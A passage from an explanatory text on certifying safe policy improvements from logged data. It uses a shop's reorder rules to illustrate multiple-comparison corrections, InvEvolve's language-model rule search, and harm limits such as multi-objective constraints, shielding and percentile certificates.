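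An organisation that can't replay its old policy on new data can instead measure the gain by keeping the old policy for a small, randomly chosen share of cases. The comparison then continues after deployment, and the old policy remains ready if the organisation has to revert.

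## Testing many candidates and redeploying over time

So far, the shop has tested one finished candidate once. Most organisations compare many candidates and repeat the process as new data arrive, and each further test is another chance to certify a policy that is worse than the current one.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

The candidate with the highest estimated gain has usually been lucky, as in the example of the shop's twenty rules. Suppose the true gains of the shop's candidates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates have a standard error of 0.2, and both are normally distributed. Then, on average, half of the top-scoring candidate's estimated lead over the average candidate is luck. The amount of luck grows with the number of candidates. If no rule has any true gain, the highest estimate among 60 rules will be about 0.46 on average, compared with 0.37 among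 twenty.

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this leads to a bad decision. It studies policies that treat everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. In one simulation, the treatment was slightly harmful on average at every score, so the baseline of treating nobody was the best policy. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain replaced that baseline with a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

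### How errors add up over rounds

The 2015 procedure by Thomas and colleagues can run in rounds. Each round finds and tests a candidate, then collects more runs with the best policy approved so far. The chance of approving a worse policy is at most δ in each round, so the chance of doing so at least once in k rounds is at most min(1, kδ). Thomas corrected this bound from the original min(1, 2δ), which at δ = 0.05 is 10% for any number of rounds. The corrected bound is 25% for five rounds and 100% for 20, so it offers no assurance after 20 rounds.

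The correction uses the *union bound* (Boole's inequality): the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If the rounds were independent, the limit for k rounds would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which at δ = 0.05 is 23% for five rounds and 64% for 20. Thomas leaves open whether this lower limit applies to the procedure, because the rounds share training data.

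Reusing test data can also raise the error rate. The version of the procedure with the guarantee discards its test runs each time it approves a new policy, but the experiments used a version that keeps them so that later tests have more data. The old test results affect which policy collects the next runs, and therefore which candidates the procedure finds. The old runs are then no longer an independent test of those candidates, and the error rate of even a single later round can exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues expected this effect to be small compared with how conservative their strictest bound is. The error rates they observed were low, but the kδ limit doesn't cover this version.

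### What more tests cost the shop

The shop can also use the union bound in advance. To keep the total failure probability at δ over N comparisons, it allows δ/N for each, which changes the confidence radius to

B · √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / m ).

Suppose a language model writes 60 reorder rules, and the shop compares each one with a reference rule and with the best rule so far. The shop also compares five existing rules with the reference, which makes 125 comparisons a week, or 6,500 if it repeats this every week for a year. The table shows what happens to a candidate with an average gain of 2.0 over 400 weeks.

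| Comparisons sharing δ = 0.05 | Hoeffding radius | Lower bound | Weeks needed to pass | Lower bound, t-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 185 | 1.67 |
| 125 | 2.06 | −0.06 | 426 | 1.32 |
| 6,500 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 624 | 1.12 |

The candidate passes when it is the only comparison but fails as one of 125. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 125 comparisons need only 2.3 times as much data as one. The t-test still passes the candidate, but with 6,500 comparisons, each can have an error probability of only about 1 in 130,000. The shop's 400 weeks of data are too few to check whether the normal approximation is accurate for such rare errors.

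A shop with no planned end date can give week t a share of 6δ/(π²t²), because these shares sum to δ over infinitely many weeks. The radius is then 2.12 in the first week and 2.91 in week 52.

### Why an adaptive search needs fresh data

The union bound corrects for the number of comparisons, but not for a search that uses earlier test scores to choose new candidates. For such a search, the proof by Huang and colleagues also requires fresh replay data for each new candidate.

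The shop doesn't have enough data for that, because giving each of the 60 candidates its own 400 weeks would take about 460 years of records. If the shop instead divided its 400 weeks among them, each would get six or seven weeks and the radius would be about 16, which is more than the largest possible gain of 10.

Weekly redeployment has the same problem, because next week's log will share 399 of its 400 weeks with this week's. If the shop used only new weeks, it would need 185 of them to certify a gain of 2.0 with a single test, so it could approve such a change about once every three and a half years.

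The shop would do better to search freely on 80 weeks of data and test only the final candidate on the other 320. If the average gain in those 320 weeks is again 2.0, the candidate passes by 0.48.

The shop could also limit the feedback by hiding the test weeks from the model, telling it only that every earlier candidate failed, and stopping as soon as one passes. The shop could then have listed all 60 candidates in advance, so it can use all 400 weeks for every test. With 60 comparisons against the reference, the radius is 1.97 and the candidate passes by 0.03. The shop gets 60 chances to find a good rule, but the model can't use how narrowly a candidate failed to improve the next one.

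### Testing similar candidates together

Two reorder rules that differ by one unit of stock give almost the same result in most weeks, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The union bound doesn't account for this. With normally distributed errors, a single test at δ = 0.05 requires an estimated gain of 1.64 standard errors. The union bound raises this to 1.96 for two candidates, but 1.80 is enough if their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

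CSPI-MT makes use of these correlations as follows.

1. Use 20% of the records to choose cutoffs. Start with the one most likely to pass, then consider those with higher estimated gains, the most strongly correlated first. Keep each one if all the cutoffs on the list would still be likely to pass.
2. Use the other 80% to estimate each cutoff's gain over the baseline and the correlations between the errors.
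3. Simulate 10,000 sets of errors with those correlations. Find the number of standard errors that the largest error in a set exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Subtract that many standard errors from each estimated gain. A cutoff passes if the result is above zero.
5. Of the cutoffs that pass, choose the one with the highest estimated gain on all the records. This choice can't break the guarantee, because the bounds hold for every tested cutoff at once.

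Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with a t-test version of the 2015 procedure, which they adapted to test the difference between two policies. At a 5% error rate, CSPI-MT found a passing policy more than twice as often as the t-test version in two simulations. It found one about 50% more often on data from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers, where the policies used age to assign people to public instead of private counselling. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality never found one.

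Most of this improvement doesn't come from testing several cutoffs. CSPI, which tests only one, also more than doubled the pass rate in the simulations and raised it by about half on the job data. Both methods use a doubly robust estimator, which is less noisy than the older procedure's importance weighting. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where the treatment affected only people with very high or very low scores.

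In the simulation where the baseline was best, both methods kept their error rates below the chosen level. The paper gives the sample size for this test as both 2,000 and 12,000. The guarantee is exact only as the sample grows without limit, and it covers single yes-or-no decisions. It also requires choosing the cutoffs before looking at the test records, so the search can't be adjusted in response to test results.

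### One certificate for many comparisons

The model sets of Petrik and colleagues avoid that restriction because their bounds hold for every policy at once if the true environment is in the set. Zhu and colleagues extend this idea to agents that choose each comparison after seeing the results of earlier ones. The chance of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement is then at most α + Σδ_i, where α is the chance that the true environment is outside the set and δ_i is the chance of an error in evaluating comparison i within the learned model.

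In a small test environment, one shared certificate covered 200 such comparisons using 664 real observations, while separate certificates used 350,400. The chance of any false approval stayed below 5%. However, the shared certificate requires samples of every state-action pair, and the number of samples per pair grows with the number of states. It therefore suits small problems in which an organisation can try every action.

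### A language model that writes stock rules

InvEvolve combines an adaptive search with repeated deployment. Huang and colleagues start with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter language model, and train it on ten inventory problems. The model receives a reward of 1 if its rule is valid and costs less than the best of five classical rules, and 0 otherwise. One of the five is the *base-stock* rule, which always orders up to a fixed level, as the shop's old rule did.

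At each update, the procedure works as follows.

1. The manager chooses one of the classical rules as the reference.
2. The system replays the other classical rules, and the rule now in use, against the reference. A rule passes the safety gate if the lower bound on its gain is at least ξ, the margin for changes after logging. The passing rule with the highest upper bound becomes the *champion*. If none passes, the reference does.
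3. The language model writes a new rule, using the scores and decisions from earlier rounds.
4. The system replays the new rule against both the reference and the champion. The new rule becomes champion if it passes the safety gate and its lower bound against the champion is at least ξ + ε, where ε is the smallest improvement worth making.
5. After up to J rounds, the system looks at every valid rule it has tried. Of those that pass the safety gate, it deploys the one with the highest upper bound against the reference. If none passes, it deploys the reference.

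A rule must pass both gates to replace the champion, but the last step considers every rule that passes the safety gate. The deployed rule may therefore not be the champion.

Each deployed rule has to match a reference chosen from the classical rules, so small losses can't build up from one update to the next, as they could with Deep SPI. But the new rule can be worse than the one it replaces, and the guarantee is weak if the manager chooses a weak reference.

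### The chance of harm and the chance of improvement

The single-period theorem gives a lower limit on the chance that, in period t, the system promotes a rule that is no worse than the reference and better than the previous champion by at least ε:

1 − δ_t − (1 − q_t)^J.

Here δ_t is the failure probability for all the period's comparisons together, and q_t is the smallest chance in any round that the model writes a rule good enough to pass both gates whenever the confidence bounds hold. With δ_t = 0.05 and 60 rounds, the limit is about 90% if q_t is 5% and about 40% if q_t is 1%.

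A rule that good must have a true replay gain over the reference of at least ξ plus twice the radius, and a gain over the champion of at least ε more than that. With ξ = 0.5 and a radius of 2.06, the shop would need a rule with a true gain of at least 4.63 a week. If no such rule exists, q_t is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

As stated, the theorem also requires a positive q_t in every round, even after several promotions. In the shop's case, each qualifying rule must beat the champion by more than 4, and no two rules can differ by more than 10, so after two such promotions no rule could qualify. The condition can be relaxed to hold only until the first promotion, because the proof needs only one.

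The rolling theorem covers T periods. With probability at least

1 − Σ [ δ_t + (1 − q̄_t)^J ],

every deployed rule is at least as good as its reference, and there is a limit on how far the deployed rules fall short of the best rules the tests could certify. q̄_t is the chance per round of writing a rule close to that best one.

This formula makes the procedure look less safe than it is, because it combines the chance of deploying a worse rule with the chance of not finding a good one. The safety part of the proof doesn't use q̄_t. If the confidence bounds hold and ξ is large enough, every rule that passes the safety gate is at least as good as the reference, however poor the model's other proposals are. The chance of ever deploying a rule worse than its reference is therefore at most Σδ_t.

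Suppose the shop updates its rule weekly for a year, with δ_t = 0.05/52, J = 60 and q̄_t = 5%. The combined formula gives a negative number, so it provides no useful guarantee, but the chance that every deployment is safe is still at least 95%. A shop that used δ_t = 0.05 every week would not have this 95% guarantee, because the δ_t values would sum to 2.6.

The limit on the shortfall is too loose to help the shop. In each period, it is four times the radius, plus 2ξ, plus a tolerance for how far a rule may be from the best. With a radius of 2.50 and ξ = 0.5, the limit is at least 11 a week, but no rule can gain more than 10.

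### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used 30 simulated demand records for items ranging from cloud computing to restaurant ingredients. None of the items had appeared in training. The model worked with 100 days of demand, and its final rule then ran on the next 30 days. That rule beat the best classical rule in 25 of the 30 cases, compared with 13 for the same model before training.

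The average saving of 15.9% counts only the 25 successful cases. If the other five broke even, the average over all 30 would be about 13%, and if they lost money, it would be lower. An organisation that wants to avoid harm needs to know how bad those five were.

Selection may also explain some of the 25 successes. During training, the success rate on these same 30 cases rose from 43% to 83% and then fell to 67%. Huang and colleagues report results for the best saved version of the model. If they used these scores to choose it, some of the 83% is probably luck, as with the best-looking of 60 reorder rules.

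The second experiment used real retail sales, with a year of history before each 30-day test. InvEvolve beat the best classical rule in 20 of 30 cases, compared with 16 for a deep-learning method and 11 for a reinforcement-learning method. The lead of four cases over the deep-learning method could easily be chance. InvEvolve's average saving was 9.2%, again counting only successes, or about 6% over all 30 cases if it matched the classical rule in the other 10.

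In the third experiment, the model extended the *capped base-stock* rule, which orders enough to fill the gap up to a target level but never more than a fixed cap. One of its new rules, Tilted-PIC, fills only part of the gap and raises the cap when the gap is large. Across 96 simulated scenarios, Tilted-PIC cost over 2% less than the capped rule in 41 and over 2% more in 8, and at worst it cost 4.2% more. Tilted-PIC is identical to the capped rule under certain settings, so with perfect tuning it could never have done worse, but the automatic tuning tried only 50 combinations of settings and sometimes missed better ones. An organisation can avoid this kind of loss by including the old rule's settings among those it tries.

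None of the three experiments tests the gates. A failure in the first two means only that the final rule did not beat the best classical rule, which may not be the reference. A case in which the system safely kept a classical rule would also count as a failure. To test the gates, Huang and colleagues would have to count how often a rule that passed was worse than its reference, and repeat the search with the gates switched off.

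The first two experiments also don't meet the theorems' conditions. With only 100 days of data, Hoeffding's radius is too large to be useful. For the shop, 14 weeks and 125 comparisons would give a radius of 11, so no rule could pass. The experiments therefore used a radius based on the t-test. Huang and colleagues recommend applying this radius to averages over seven-day blocks, but they call it a heuristic and say it doesn't establish the theorems' condition that all the confidence bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ_t.

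The data weren't fresh either, because the model wrote, tuned and compared its rules on the same 100 days. Tuning also adds comparisons that aren't included in the count of 125. At 50 combinations of settings per rule, 60 rules become 3,000 versions. The experiments are good evidence that the trained model can write better stock rules, but they can't show how often the procedure would certify a worse rule.

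Zhu and colleagues tested a similar gate in simulated environments where they could calculate every plan's true value. Over 11,520 requests, the gate reduced the share of harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30%.

An organisation can test its own procedure in the same way before relying on it. The shop could simulate 1,000 logs in which every rule the model might write is slightly worse than the reference, then run the complete search on each log, including feedback and tuning. If the procedure works as intended at δ = 0.05, it should certify a new rule for no more than about 50 of the logs.

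## Adding limits on harm to the promise of a better average

The shop's certificate is about the average gain, which can rise while something important gets worse. Suppose the new reorder rule gains 2.2 in 49 weeks out of 50 and loses 8 in the other, when a late delivery leaves the shelf empty for days. The average gain is still about 2.0, so the rule passes the test and the certificate is correct.

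A better average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a fifth of the shop's customers can come only on Saturdays.

| Customers | Share of customers | Served, old rule | Served, new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekday | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Saturday | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 91.2% |

The shop now serves more people, but twice as many Saturday customers leave with nothing.

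An organisation can guard against such harm by certifying each outcome separately, forbidding actions that might cause a disaster, or certifying the low end of the results instead of the average.

### Several outcomes at once

The shop can run its test once for each outcome and split the failure probability δ among the tests. If the gain in every outcome lies between −10 and 10, testing three outcomes raises the confidence radius only from 1.36 to 1.55. But if a candidate leaves one outcome unchanged, the lower bound on the gain in that outcome is about −1.55, so the candidate fails. The shop therefore has to allow some loss on each outcome, even if it expects none.

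Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, build such limits into the learning algorithm. They require

P( J_k(π) ≥ J_k(π_b) − ζ for every outcome k ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J_k is the return for outcome k. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one with the highest weighted sum of outcomes, using weights that the user chooses.

The weights alone don't keep each outcome from getting worse. In the ordering example, SPIBB moved a probability of 0.5 from small orders to medium ones, which raised the estimated savings by 0.20. Suppose the shop also scores freshness, at 2.0 for a small order and 1.5 for a medium one. The same move lowers freshness by 0.25. If savings count twice as much as freshness, the weighted sum still rises by 0.15, so a learner that protects only the sum would make the change.

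Multi-Objective SPIBB adds a constraint for every state s and outcome k:

Σ_a π(a|s) · A_k(s, a) ≥ 0.

The *advantage* A_k(s, a) is the estimated change in outcome k from taking action a once in state s before returning to the baseline. The constraint applies the advantageous condition from the repaired Soft-SPIBB to each outcome separately, which rules out the move to medium orders. The algorithm also uses Soft-SPIBB's budget ϵ for changes to uncertain actions, and its theorem limits the loss on each outcome to ϵV_max/(1 − γ).

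Adding outcomes requires little extra data, because the error measure grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a union bound over ten outcomes instead of one needs about 26% more records for the same accuracy. The larger drawback is that each added outcome rules out more changes to the policy. The constraint applies in every state, so the policy can't make up for slightly staler goods in one state with fresher goods in another.

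The theorem may also have a gap. Scholl and colleagues objected that Soft-SPIBB's proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to values from an estimated model. Multi-Objective SPIBB also computes its advantage values from an estimated model, so the objection seems to apply to its theorem.

### Guardrails when there are thousands of candidates

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) addresses one-step decisions, such as whether to send a customer a text message. The user chooses a *goal* to maximise and *guardrails* to protect. With probability at least 1 − δ, every guardrail j must stay at or above 1 + w_j times its baseline value, so w_j = −0.05 permits a 5% loss and w_j = 0 permits none.

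Unlike methods that split the data, SNPL uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it.

1. For each candidate, find the lowest of its lower bounds across the guardrails and add random noise. Keep the candidate if the result exceeds a threshold that is also noisy. Stop after keeping a set number of candidates.
2. Recalculate the bounds for those candidates at a stricter error level, and discard any candidate with a bound at or below zero.
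3. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated goal, or the baseline if none remains.

The noise limits how much any single record can affect which candidates survive, so the selection can't fit chance patterns in the data too closely. A modest correction then makes the bounds valid again. With the settings in the main experiment, the correction lowers the error level from 10% to about 8.1%, but the bounds have to cover only ten candidates instead of 2,949, which makes the main term of the confidence radius about 28% smaller.

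That experiment used records from a randomised trial of text messages at a technology company. The new policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline and could raise messaging costs by up to 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found a passing policy 99.3% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative. It never violated a guardrail in the 300 simulations, although these all drew on the same 13,000 or so records.

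SNPL does worse than a union bound over all candidates when the effects are easy to detect. In a simulation with 2,500 candidates and clearer effects, SNPL found a passing policy 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the union bound. Its noise causes it to discard good candidates that the union bound would have certified. SNPL also requires known logging probabilities and doesn't cover decisions that affect later states.

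### Forbidding actions that may lead to disaster

Some outcomes are so bad that the organisation wants to keep their probability low from every state. SPIBB can't ensure this, because it copies the baseline's rare actions, including dangerous ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes the dangerous actions before SPIBB starts. The user labels some states as *unsafe* and others as *targets*, and specifies which transitions are possible. The method estimates the probabilities of those transitions from the log.

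1. Estimate the probability of each possible transition and put an interval around it. The radius is √( ln(2M/δ) / 2N(s, a) ), where M is the number of possible transitions in the whole model. All the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Give target states a score of 1 and unsafe states a score of 0. For every other state and action, calculate R(s, a), the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. This calculation uses the worst probabilities in the intervals and assumes that the safest actions follow.
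3. Allow an action only if R(s, a) is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk. The allowed actions form the *shield*.
4. Remove the forbidden actions from the baseline and share their probability equally among the allowed ones. Then run SPIBB with this *shielded baseline*, treating every forbidden action as rare so that its probability stays at zero.

Suppose an action has led to an unsafe state in 2% of its records and straight to a target in the rest. With 800 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, 200 records give a radius of 0.156, so the worst-case risk is 17.6% and the shield allows the action at θ = 20%. With 50 records, the worst-case risk is 33% and the shield forbids it. The action needs about 150 records to qualify.

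The experiments repeated each test 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of repetitions, and its benefit mostly disappeared with large ones.

| Environment | States | Result with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with two moving ghosts | 118,000 | The worst 1% of repetitions beat the unshielded average at every log size |
| Frozen lake with holes | 64 | The average return was almost never negative; with small logs, policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal |
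| Random problems with traps | 50 | Better than without the shield, but the average return was slightly below zero on the smallest logs |
| Boat near a waterfall | 26 | Generally better in the worst 1% |

The comparison favours the shield because the unshielded methods receive neither the labels nor the map. With fewer than five records of an action, the radius in the example is above 1, so the log adds nothing to what the map already shows. On the smallest logs, much of the shield's benefit probably comes from the labels and the map.

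The risk limit θ applies from each state onwards and ignores risks already taken. Suppose a policy takes an action with a 10% chance of disaster at each of ten steps, although a completely safe route is available after each one. Every action passes at θ = 20%, but the policy's total risk is 65%. An organisation that wants to limit the risk of a whole run therefore has to calculate that risk for the finished policy.

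The promise is now that the new policy improves on the shielded baseline, up to SPIBB's usual allowance. The shielded baseline may have a lower return than the original, so the organisation should compare the new policy with the one it actually uses. If no action in some state meets the limit, the practical algorithm allows the safest ones, and the guarantee no longer holds there.

### Certifying the low end of the results

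*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) certifies the 10th percentile of a policy's scores, the level that about 90% of its results meet or exceed. The study covered 24 language-model policies, combining six small open-weight models with two system prompts and two settings for how randomly the model chooses words. Three other language models scored the responses from 0 to 100 on safety, toxicity, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and factual accuracy. The final score was the median of the three scores minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest.

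The method needs two separate sets of prompts.

1. On 4,000 prompts, find each policy's 7.5th percentile and propose it as that policy's floor.
2. On 2,500 new prompts, count how many scores fall below the floor. If the floor were above the true 10th percentile, at least 250 would do so on average. The *p-value* is the chance of a count as low as the observed one if exactly 10% of scores fall below the floor.
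3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with δ/24, the next with δ/23, and so on, and stop at the first that is too large. This is *Holm's procedure*, which limits the chance of any false certificate to δ.
4. Choose the policy with the highest certified floor, or none if every floor fails or is too low to be useful.

One policy had a proposed floor of 62.4, and 209 of its new scores fell below that floor, which gives a p-value of 0.0029. The policy would have failed under a plain union bound, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0021. Its p-value was the tenth smallest, and Holm's procedure requires at most 0.0033 at that rank, so the policy passed and had the highest certified floor.

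The policy with the best average score, 82.4, had a 10th percentile of only 49.6. The policy StepCOPS usually selected had an average of 78.6 and a 10th percentile of 65.1. Over 500 repetitions, the certified floor was correct for the selected policy 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%, and the method selected no policy in 2.4% of them.

This certificate doesn't show that the new policy's 10th percentile is at least as high as the baseline's. If the baseline has a certified floor of 58 but a true 10th percentile of 66, a new policy with a floor of 62.4 could still have a lower 10th percentile. The organisation would also need an upper bound on the baseline's 10th percentile, and the new policy's floor would have to be above that bound.

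A 10th percentile also does not limit how bad the lowest tenth of results are. Certifying rarer harms takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of weeks lose 8 or more, the shop needs 299 weeks without such a loss. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995 such weeks, or about 57 years.

The floor applies to the judges' scores on the chosen prompts. To extend it to deployment, the organisation also needs the 10th percentile of the scores to be no higher than that of the real outcome. Shihab and colleagues checked this condition on simulated robots, where they could run the policies. With a doubly robust score with capped weights, the condition held for 76.4% of 140 combinations of policy and task. With a more pessimistic score, it held for 93.6%.

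No method can establish the condition from the log alone if the new policy relies on an action that the old one never took. If that action's reward could be either −1 or +1, no such method can certify a reward above −1 for it.

### Selecting whole safe runs

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the training data before anyone trains a policy. A recorded run counts as unsafe if its total cost, such as the number of collisions, exceeds a set limit. A network learns which states are safer from comparisons of short clips, then scores each run by the average safety of its states.

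The method draws 200 runs at random and labels each only by whether it exceeded the budget. It tests the highest-scoring 15% of runs, then larger selections, and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe is at most 10%. The top 15% contains about 30 of the 200 labelled runs, and it passes only if at most about four of those are unsafe. A policy then imitates the selected runs.

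The usual alternative keeps all the runs but gives more weight to safer steps. Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail over long horizons, using the example of a corridor with a safe and a risky action at every step. One run in five comes from an expert who always acts safely, and in the other runs each step has a 70% chance of being safe. The safe action makes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the records at each step. A policy that imitates these frequencies gets through ten steps without a risky action only 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰), although more than 20% of the ten-step runs in the log were completely safe.

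Giving safe actions 20 times the weight raises their probability to 98.4%, but the policy still completes only 21% of 100-step runs safely. The weight needed to complete 95% of runs safely grows in proportion to run length and reaches about 6,200 at 1,000 steps. Imitating only the completely safe runs gives a policy that is safe for any run length, because those runs contain no risky actions.

The proof rules out weights with a fixed limit. Dropping all the risky steps would also solve the corridor if exact costs were available for every step. Real tasks are less clear-cut. On one, five of eleven versions of step-by-step weighting stayed within the budget.

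On 15 simulated robot tasks, the full method produced policies that stayed within the limit on harm in 12, compared with 2 for imitating all the data. It could certify the training data on only 4 tasks. On the other 11, it reported that it could not certify the data and used a cautious selection instead.

Training on certified data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even a policy trained entirely on safe runs had a cost of 37. Certificates are suspect when they are rare. On another task, fewer than 1% of random draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The method also doesn't guarantee a reward at least as high as the baseline's, so the organisation still has to test the finished policy.

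### Labels, baselines and changing conditions

Every limit on harm depends on someone identifying the harm correctly. If the shop labels an empty shelf as unsafe but doesn't label spoiled stock, a shield will allow orders that lead to spoilage, and more records won't reveal the omission. Language-model judges can all miss the same harm. Haroon and Fleming generated their comparisons and labels from the simulators' own cost functions, so their main results don't show how well human labels would work.

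Multi-Objective SPIBB and SNPL also assume that the baseline is acceptable, since a new policy that repeats the baseline's failures can still pass. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) sets absolute limits instead. It gives each violation a cost of 1 and requires the expected discounted cost to stay below a limit the user chooses. If the baseline itself breaks that limit, it is not a safe fallback, and the organisation needs another, such as stopping the automated decisions.

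All of these guarantees also assume that conditions stay the same, and rare harms are especially sensitive to change. Suppose 1% of the shop's future weeks are unlike any in its records. If gains range from −10 to 10, those weeks can lower the average gain by at most 0.2. But if they are all disasters, the disaster rate can rise from 0.5% to about 1.5%. A shift margin large enough for the average can be far too small for the disaster rate, so the shop should set a separate margin for each outcome it wants to protect.
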